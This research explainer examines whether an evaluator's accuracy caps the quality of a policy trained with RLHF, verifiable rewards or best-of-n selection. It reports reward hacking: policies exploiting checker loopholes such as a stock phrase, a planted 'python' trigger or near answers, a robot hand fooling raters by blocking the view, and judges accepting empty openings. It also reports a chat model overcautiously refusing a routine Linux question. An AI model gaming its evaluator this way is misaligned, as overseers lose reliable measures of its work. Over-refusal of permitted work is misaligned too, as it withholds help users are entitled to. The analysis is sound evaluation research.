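# Does an evaluator's accuracy limit the quality of the policy trained on it?

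## What the ceiling claim says

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually improve it further by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, and every evaluator makes mistakes. A common claim in machine learning is that the evaluator's accuracy sets an upper limit on the quality of the trained model. The claim has several versions, and some may be true even if others are false.

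The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a prompt. The *true reward* is the quality developers want in those outputs, such as the validity of a proof, the correctness of a program or the faithfulness of a summary. Developers can rarely specify this quality exactly, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they use an evaluator's score in its place. Experiments on evaluators need something to compare that score with, so researchers take an expensive measurement, called a *trusted check*, and treat it as the true reward.

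An evaluator is accurate to the extent that it agrees with the true reward. A *verifier* accepts or rejects single outputs, so its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. A verifier that accepts 45 of 50 correct solutions and rejects 40 of 50 wrong ones is 85% accurate. Evaluators that give graded scores have no verdicts to count, so researchers test them on pairs of outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as the true reward, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

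An evaluator's measured accuracy on pairs can be surprisingly low, and it can vary widely depending on which outputs are compared. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models, Meta built a *reward model* for helpfulness, an evaluator that learns from people's comparisons between outputs. It agreed with human raters on 63.2% of the pairs in Meta's own helpfulness test. Agreement was 80.7% on pairs where the raters had found one answer significantly better, and 54.7% on pairs where they could barely separate the two.

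### How an evaluator shapes a policy

The simplest method, *best-of-n*, leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt, has the evaluator score them and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy is then the model combined with the selection step. With *Llama 2*, Meta also trained the model on the winning outputs so that it would produce more like them. Selection can only pick from what the model has produced, so even a perfect evaluator cannot choose a correct output if none of the n is correct.

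*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) changes the model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. People first judge samples of the model's output, often by choosing the better of two. The developers then fit a reward model to those judgements. For pairs, a standard loss is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is the score that the reward model assigns; the loss shrinks as the preferred output's score rises above the other's. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

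average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began, and λ sets the price of moving.

RLHF therefore uses two evaluators, with the reward model trained on the human raters' judgments. The raters make errors, and the reward model copies some of these and adds its own. It also scores every string of text, sensible or not. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that too much reinforcement learning can leave a policy producing nonsense that still scores highly.

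In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the generated code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Usually, the policy answers the same prompt several times, each answer scores 1 or 0, and the training step compares each score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. The two that passed are 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the six that failed are 0.25 below it and become less likely. Common versions also divide by the spread of the scores. If all eight answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

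A program is often a more reliable judge than a tired rater, but a checker that matches strings can reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", and a finite set of tests can pass faulty code.

In all three methods, the policy learns only from the evaluator's scores and never from the true reward, so a ceiling sounds plausible.

### Who holds the claim

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) contains the most emphatic statement of the ceiling claim. In it, David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, wrote that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an AI agent can achieve. By prejudgement they mean that an expert rates a proposed action without seeing what it leads to. For example, a doctor scores a fitness plan without waiting to find out whether the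 patient's resting heart rate falls. If the plan is better than the doctor realizes, it gets a low score and training steers the agent away from it, so the agent cannot discover strategies that its rater underappreciates.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is the *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the consequences of the action, such as exam results, measured tensile strength or error rates. People can still supply it. In one example, someone who eats a cake and reports whether it tasted good gives a grounded reward, but an expert who rates the recipe in advance does not. They also point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

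This argument does not depend on how often the rater is wrong. A doctor could judge 95 plans out of 100 correctly but block every discovery by marking down the five that go beyond current medical knowledge. A careless doctor who makes thirty mistakes unrelated to the plans' novelty might block none. Silver and Sutton describe a blind spot for such discoveries, which has little effect on a rater's average accuracy.

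Grounded signals do not remove the evaluator's errors either. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a cleaning robot whose reward comes straight from the environment. The robot earns the reward when it detects no trash, so it could break its own camera to get it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such problems can occur and suggest that user feedback could correct the reward during training.

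Silver has since built a company, Ineffable Intelligence, around the idea. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in the company, says it aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and plans to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

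Researchers who work on RLHF have made similar claims. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), calls RLHF "fundamentally limited" by people's capacity to evaluate output correctly. But they treated that limit as movable and trained an AI critic to point out bugs. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. Casper and colleagues list people's inability to judge difficult tasks among the problems that cannot be solved within RLHF. They cite a study in which raters with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because this looked the same on screen as reaching for it.

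In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) take up Silver and Sutton's programme, starting from the premise that human judgement cannot keep pace with what models now produce. But they also warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more easily a policy can exploit it.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the word "ceiling" for a different limit, one caused by what it terms objective mismatch. RLHF has three parts (the reward model, the training of the policy and the tests that developers run on the finished model), and each has its own numerical target. Developers tend to assume that progress on one means progress on the others. Lambert and Calandra argue that this often fails, and that the benefits of RLHF will stay out of reach until the parts fit together. One symptom they cite is a Llama 2 chat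 model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task. They also note that reward models in practice reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, and they suspect that this shortfall contributes to the mismatch. But the ceiling they describe comes from badly connected goals, so it is not evidence that a policy cannot be right more often than its evaluator.

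### Four versions of the claim

Much of the confusion comes from treating the following statements as one:

- *Skill version*: a policy cannot do a task better than its evaluator can do that task.
- *Error-rate version*: a policy cannot be right more often than its evaluator's judgements are right.
- *Ranking version*: the more accurate of two evaluators trains the better policy.
- *Recognition version*: training cannot reliably improve a policy in ways its evaluator cannot detect.

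*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the skill version when it says that human performance may be a bottleneck for reward models built on human preferences. The skill version does not hold as a general rule. A program that cannot play Go can decide who has won a game, and AlphaZero needed nothing more from its evaluator. RLHF also relies on evaluation being easier than production, and McAleese and colleagues note that people typically find it faster and easier to evaluate an output than to produce an ideal one. The skill version is appealing because people who cannot do a task are often poor judges of it too. For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes labelers who rate a correct answer badly because they do not understand it. But this problem concerns the labelers' judgment, so it belongs to the recognition version.

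The ranking version is the working assumption behind most leaderboards for reward models. *Llama 2* states that, everything else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. The claim depends heavily on that condition. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not necessarily give a better policy. One theoretical reason to expect such results is that an accuracy score counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, while Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in the reward do almost no harm and others even speed up learning.

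*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* provides evidence against the ranking version of the claim, but its result does not affect Silver and Sutton's argument. Concluding from it that the limits of human raters do not matter much confuses the two claims. Readers can also confuse them in the other direction. If raters overlook half the critical errors in a summary, that is good evidence for the recognition version, but it does not show that half of the errors must survive training.

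The error-rate version is the only one of the four that puts a number on the ceiling, which makes it easy to test.

### A 70% evaluator and a 99% evaluator

Take a verifier that gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and that gets a random 30% of its judgements wrong. Random here means that the chance of an error does not depend on anything about the output. A correct output then earns 1 with probability 0.7, so its expected reward is 0.7. A wrong output earns 1 only when the verifier slips, so its expected reward is 0.3. If the policy is correct with probability q, its expected reward is

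0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Expected reward rises with q until q = 1, so the policy that maximizes it is always correct, even though its evaluator is right only 70% of the time. That policy would score 0.7 on average, so the evaluator's scores would understate its accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi give the general formula for errors that depend only on whether the output is correct. A wrong output's expected reward is the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts). A correct output's expected reward is higher by 1 minus the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects). Here the difference is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. With symmetric random errors, the difference is positive at any accuracy above 50%, though only 0.02 at 51%, and the policy that maximizes expected reward is always correct. Below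 50%, the difference is negative and the maximizing policy is always wrong. The verifier's accuracy therefore determines whether training moves the policy toward correct or wrong outputs, but does not limit how far it moves in proportion to that accuracy.

The result describes the policy that maximizes expected reward. A real training run may stop well short of that policy because random errors slow learning, and best-of-n with a single noisy verdict per output does not reach it either. The result also requires errors that the policy cannot predict. A program usually returns the same verdict each time it checks the same output, so its mistakes average out only if the policy cannot learn which outputs the program misjudges.

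Suppose a much better verifier is tested on 500 correct outputs and 500 wrong ones. Five of the wrong outputs consist only of a certain stock phrase, which is never a correct answer on its own but which the verifier always accepts. The verifier rejects the other 495 wrong outputs, along with five correct ones at random. It therefore judges 990 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 99%.

| Output | Expected reward, 70% evaluator | Expected reward, 99% evaluator |
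|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Wrong, other than the phrase | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, the phrase alone | 0.30 | 1 |

The policy that maximizes expected reward under the 99% evaluator always writes only the phrase, so it is never correct. The phrase earns 0.01 more expected reward than a correct answer because the evaluator randomly rejects a few correct answers. Without those rejections, both would earn 1 on prompts the policy can solve, and the phrase would still earn more on prompts the policy can't solve. The evaluator is still 99% accurate on the original test set, but its accuracy is zero on the outputs of the trained policy.

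The error-rate version fails for the 70% evaluator, because the policy trained on it is right far more often than the evaluator is. The ranking version fails when the two evaluators are compared, because the less accurate one trains the better policy. Neither case tests the skill version, because neither depends on whether the evaluator could solve the task itself. The recognition version fits both cases. Over many judgements, the 70% evaluator scores correct outputs 0.4 higher than wrong ones on average. The 99% evaluator cannot distinguish the phrase from a correct answer, so training against it, however long it continues, will not move the policy from the phrase to correct answers.

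The second case has a close counterpart in a real training run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on simple arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, who altered the checker so that it wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The policy solved 85.6% of the tasks at the first attempt with a clean checker and 0.6% with the altered one. The damage depended on the flaw being reliable, since the policy did not exploit a planted trigger that worked only half the time.

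## Measuring how well the evaluator judges

For many tasks, judging an output takes much less ability than producing it, so a policy's skill is not necessarily limited to that of the evaluator it is trained on.

### Judging without being able to do

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. A person who doesn't know which forces to apply at each joint can still make these choices, because the clips show everything needed to judge a backflip, whereas the flat images of the simulated hand left out information the evaluator needed.

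A proof checker is a more extreme case. Lean, a widely used one, checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. The part of Lean that does this cannot find proofs, but it can verify a proof of any theorem stated in that language. A policy trained against it can therefore become far better at proving theorems than its evaluator.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, and a bad translation of the original problem can make that statement trivial or unprovable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings of possible faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. They also describe a system that used a model to translate answers into Lean before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

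Most tasks have no such checker. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, argues that evaluation should still be easier than generation, even for work as open-ended as alignment research. Models can also help evaluators. A bug in a long program may be very hard to find, but a reviewer can confirm it much more easily if a model points to the faulty line. Someone also has to evaluate the model's criticism, but Leike expects this to be easier still, and models can help with that evaluation too.

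The argument that judging is easier than doing is weaker when the evaluator does not know what to look for. An engineer who checks a bridge design against a list of loads will approve a design that fails under a load missing from the list. Noticing the missing load may take more expertise than designing a bridge that withstands the listed ones. Researchers therefore have to measure whether judging is easier than doing for each task.

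### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a measure of how much a verifier's judgements are worth to a particular model. Let f be the model that generates outputs and g the model that verifies them. The verifier scores each output y to a prompt x, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. The reweighted policy f_g produces outputs in proportion to

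f(y | x) × w(score of y).

With the simplest rule, w is 1 for outputs that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so f_g is just the model with its low-scoring outputs thrown away. If U is the average true reward, the *generation-verification gap* is

gap(f, g) = U(f_g) − U(f).

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 80% of the answers that pass the filter are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. For a model that answers 99% correctly, the gap can be at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by its largest possible value.

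They measured the gap for open models from 2024 and earlier. Each model produced 128 answers per question and judged each of its own answers once. On grade-school and competition maths, medium and large models usually had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a score. The smallest models, and the older Llama-2 7B, had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method, although they solved some of the problems.

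On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a correct trivia answer depends on whether the model has learned the fact, and a model that has not learned it has no extra knowledge to judge the answer with.

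Their sudoku result is more surprising. On 4×4 puzzles, only the largest models, at 70 billion parameters or more, had a substantial gap, even though checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers and solving is much harder, at least for large grids. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it kept were right. The gap was about zero for the smaller Qwen-2 models. A particular evaluator may therefore be unable to verify solutions to a task even when checking them is easy in principle.

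The gap also depends on both the generator and the verifier. When Song and colleagues used different models for the two roles, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator.

### False positives, false negatives and J

The gap depends on both the verifier's mistakes and the generator's strength. To measure the verifier alone, a developer needs its false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs it accepts) and its false negative rate (the share of correct outputs it rejects). For the 85% accurate verifier from the first section, these are 20% and 10%.

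*Youden's J* is the difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong output, as in the first section's example:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

Here J is 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to summarize how well a verifier separates correct outputs from wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so its verdict carries no information. Below 0, it accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

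A useless verifier can have high accuracy. If 90% of the outputs are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0. Many papers report *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, but it also depends on the generator. The table applies the verifier above to three generators, assuming its error rates stay the same.

| Correct outputs before filtering | Accuracy | Precision | Gap | J |
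|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 33% | 23 points | 0.7 |
| 50% | 85% | 82% | 32 points | 0.7 |
| 90% | 89% | 98% | 8 points | 0.7 |

The last row shows that precision can be high even when a verifier accepts many of the wrong outputs it receives. This verifier accepts one in five of them, yet 98% of the outputs it accepts are correct because the generator rarely produces wrong ones.

For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the gap on a single prompt follows directly from J. If the generator is correct with probability q, then

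gap = q(1 − q) × J / (share of outputs accepted).

Filtering therefore helps whenever J is positive and the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. How much it helps depends on which errors lower J. Suppose half the outputs are correct. A verifier that rejects 30% of the correct outputs but never accepts a wrong one has a J of 0.7, and everything it accepts is correct. A verifier that accepts every correct output and 30% of the wrong ones also has a J of 0.7, but only 77% of what it accepts is correct. It is therefore useful to know both error rates when choosing a verifier.

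### Scores and thresholds

A reward model gives scores, so its error rates depend on where the developer draws the line. Suppose one scores outputs from 0 to 10:

| Lowest score accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 2% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 98% | 70% | 0.28 |

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted, for every possible threshold. Strict thresholds lie near the bottom left and lenient ones near the top right. Random scores would give the diagonal, and Rad and colleagues point out that J is the curve's height above it.

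The threshold with the highest J is not always the best one to use. With a generator that is right half the time, a threshold of 5 gives a precision of 80%, and a threshold of 8 gives 95% but rejects more than half of the correct outputs. If generating more outputs takes little compute, the stricter threshold is often the better choice.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Where outputs are simply right or wrong, this is the accuracy on pairs that Razin and colleagues use. Because the area averages over the whole curve, two reward models with the same accuracy on pairs can perform very differently at high score thresholds, which matter most to a developer who keeps only the top-scoring output of many.

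*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the ROC curve for a single question and generator. This is more careful than the usual practice of pooling a whole test set, because the same reward model can separate good answers from bad ones well on one question and not at all on another.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same error rates can get different outputs wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, like those of the 70% evaluator in the first section, from systematic ones. With random errors, the false positive and false negative rates stay constant as the policy changes. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the output, such as the answer's format or a keyword, so their rate changes when the policy produces that feature more or less often.

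Their experiments on arithmetic include checkers that systematically reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. One rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting, and another rejected every correct answer written in English. A policy can learn to avoid both errors by writing differently. A third checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. This error is *exploitable*, because the policy can earn the reward with wrong answers. The third checker's false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, so its initial rate was a poor guide to its rate during training.

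A policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can find the trigger and produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes a reference design for a maths checker that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 0.01%, so when the right answer is 10,000 it also accepts 10,001. Xin tested it on 1,287 wrong answers that were each off by one. The checker accepted none of them when the right answer was below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 upward, so the overall false positive rate of 16% describes neither group. The damage is limited because a policy cannot choose how large the right answer is, but on prompts with large answers it would have no incentive to get the last digit right.

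Unit tests for code have a similar problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that weak test suites in actual use accept too many faulty programs but still distinguish correct programs from faulty ones on average, so their J is well above zero. The real bugs that earned a reward were concentrated on particular tasks, and it was possible to predict which tasks by inspecting the tests. A developer who sees only the average would not know which tests to repair.

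Errors by rule-based checkers do not look random either. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, where independent errors would give about zero. Part of that correlation may come from the prompt's difficulty, which all eight answers share.

### Error rates of real checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures how often rule-based maths checkers err. Its test set has 1,000 problems from each of four maths collections, with two responses per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, and the paper treats its judgments as correct. They agreed closely with those of two people who judged 1,000 examples. On responses from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers that three popular checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted on average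 only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest collection. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. Many of the mistakes are easy for a human reader to spot, such as rejecting "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

Xin measured such rejections without human labels. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. Four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from the same software library with different settings, and these two set-ups disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In the library's default set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a few lines of code could fix most of them. Real models do not produce all these variants equally often,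 so the figures show where checkers fail but not how often they wrongly reject a real policy's answers.

Xin also separates wrong verdicts from missing ones. The checker with the off-by-one flaw gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites because it failed to process them, but it accepted every rewrite it did judge. If a training run scores a crash as zero, the policy gets the same reward for a crash as for a rejection, but the difference matters to the developer because the two need different repairs.

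Model judges tend to err in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi collect directly comparable measurements, including two on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. We calculated J from their figures.

| Evaluator | Tested on | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
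| AceMath-7B, a reward model | Maths answers, with artificially corrupted wrong ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model is an exception to the rule about model judges. It rejects far more answers than it wrongly accepts, although the corrupted answers may have been easier to spot than natural mistakes.

The survey also reports an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false negative rate, which could be much higher or lower depending on how many correct responses the checker accepted.

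Judges can also accept outputs with no content. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the response was a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought process:". Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of judges. One small maths model accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers that came with one kind of explanation. xVerify, a verifier trained to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the tricks. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a response more chances to mislead the judge.

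Programs that check answers can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. In SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, an attacker with repeated attempts found a faulty repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. But when a language model wrote new tests to close such loopholes, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends on what it tests and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model.

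A well-targeted program can do better. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checker for each mathematical claim to test whether a proposed object was a counterexample. An author with graduate training in the subject independently judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected model outputs and traced no error to a faulty checker. With no such errors in 177 cases, the true rate is probably below 2%, at least for outputs like these.

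### Why a fixed test set misleads

All these rates measure a checker on a particular collection of outputs, which developers often build for convenience. One method is to insert a flaw into a good answer, which gives a pair where the better answer is known. Leike recommends this but warns that the choice of flaws matters a lot. OpenAI's critic model did well on inserted bugs, but it had been trained on bugs of the same kind. When reviewers instead had to spot faulty programs that a model had written by itself, they were more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

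Training that raises an evaluator's score on a fixed test can also make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to verify maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But the success rate of misleading opening phrases also rose, from 22% to 35%.

The larger problem is that training changes the outputs the evaluator has to judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a verifier's error rates depend on the model it judges. Each of 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, acted as both generator and verifier. The 4,444 problems covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator answered each problem 64 times. The verifiers then judged a sample of eight answers, half of them correct where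 possible, without seeing the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues measured how many wrong answers the verifiers caught, using only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once and taking one wrong answer from each generator. Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison between generators would confuse the strength of the generator with the difficulty of the problem.

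The verifiers got much worse as the generators got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so the same verifier's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it had accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its J would have been only 0.17. The verifiers recognised correct answers slightly more often when the generators were stronger, but not nearly enough to offset this. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers, including two that reasoned at length before judging.

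Weak models often contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic mistakes or never give a final answer, and verifiers detect these errors. Strong models make fewer of them. When they are wrong, they tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training, so we can't use the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 to predict what will happen in a training run. But other studies have found similar declines. Leike describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge each of a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems. When the model was trained purely for correct answers, people became less accurate as training went on. When the training also rewarded solutions that a small verifier could check, people became more accurate, but the model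 solved fewer problems than it could have. Song and colleagues had models train repeatedly on outputs they had filtered themselves, and the generation-verification gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Huang and colleagues found a related weakness in rule-based checkers, which reject more correct answers when the answers come from stronger models. A developer who wants to know the error rates during training has to remeasure them on the policy's current outputs.

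Problem difficulty affects how often verifiers reject correct answers (false negatives). In Zhou and colleagues' data, verifiers recognized correct answers more reliably as the problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend for most models. Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. An average over a test set with many easy problems would hide the high error rate on hard problems, where the policy most needs to learn.

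Zhou and colleagues trace much of this to the fact that a verifier without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares results. Its own answer is more often wrong on hard problems, which leads it to reject a correct answer. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. On hard multiple-choice questions, some verifiers did worse than a coin toss. For example, if a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and still accepts about half of the wrong ones.

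The skill version is partly right for evaluators that judge an answer by solving the problem themselves, because this takes nearly the same ability as solving. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a verifier rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, verification accuracy soon stopped rising with solving ability and levelled off at around 65%, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally. On the easiest problems, two models that both solved nearly everything still differed by about ten points as verifiers, so being able to solve a problem does not guarantee spotting a mistake in someone else's solution.

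## Choosing the best of many outputs with one evaluator or several

A developer who has measured an evaluator's error rates can calculate how good its selections will be. This calculation is easiest for best-of-n, because the model stays fixed.

### The limit for a verifier that accepts or rejects

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The verifier accepts a share t of the model's correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones, so f is the false positive rate and 1 − t is the false negative rate. The developer samples n answers and keeps one at random from those the verifier accepts.

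Each answer has a chance pt of being correct and accepted, and a chance (1 − p)f of being wrong and accepted. If n is large, the verifier almost certainly accepts at least one answer, and the one the developer keeps is correct with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A verifier's precision on a prompt is the share of its accepted answers that are correct. Drawing more answers cannot raise it, because the extra accepted answers are correct at the same rate.

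The table compares two verifiers, one lenient and one strict.

| Verifier | t | f | J | Accuracy at p = 0.2 | Limit at p = 0.2 | Limit at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 90% | 69% | 97% |
| Strict | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 88% | 92% | 99% |

At p = 0.2, the lenient verifier is right 90% of the time, but almost a third of the answers it selects are wrong. Most of the model's answers are wrong, so even a 10% false positive rate lets many wrong answers through. The strict verifier is slightly less accurate and rejects more than half of the correct answers, yet 92% of its selections are correct. At p = 0.8, the strict verifier's accuracy drops to 57% because there are many more correct answers for it to reject, but the share of its selections that are correct rises to 99%. The error-rate and ranking versions of the ceiling claim therefore both fail for best-of-n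 as well.

Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. At p = 0.2, the odds start at 1 to 4. The lenient verifier multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of being correct. The strict one multiplies them by 46, giving 46 to 4, or 92%. Since t cannot exceed 1, a verifier that already accepts most correct answers can raise the limit substantially only by accepting fewer wrong ones.

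The gain from filtering depends on Youden's J divided by the share of answers accepted, as in the previous section's formula for the gap, so J alone ranks the two verifiers incorrectly here. The strict verifier has a lower J but produces the larger gain, because it accepts only 10% of answers while the lenient one accepts 26%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) finds the same relationship when the first accepted answer is kept, provided that there is no limit on how far the selected policy can move from the original model.

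The limit also implies that an accepted answer is less trustworthy on a harder prompt, where p is lower. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted one, and human experts then re-examined a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models that re-examined answers from the hardest group marked only 24% and 13% of them wrong.

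These errors matter more if the developer trains the model on the selected answers. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. When the pairs came from two attempts per problem, the model averaged 21.7% on five maths benchmarks. With sixteen attempts, it had three times as many pairs but averaged 20.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower score to lucky guesses, which reach the right result through faulty reasoning. But an answer that appears only after many attempts is also unusual for the model and may be harder to learn from, and this comparison does not separate the two explanations.

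### What a finite budget delivers

A strict verifier needs many answers to choose from. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for any n. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the limit, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. The table shows the formula's values for the two verifiers at p = 0.2, next to the *coverage*, the chance that at least one of the n answers is correct.

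| Answers drawn | Coverage | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 32% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 75% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 69% | 89% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 69% | 92% |

The lenient verifier is better for up to 12 answers, and the strict one is better from 13 onward. Drawing more than 16 answers with the lenient verifier wastes compute, even though coverage is still rising.

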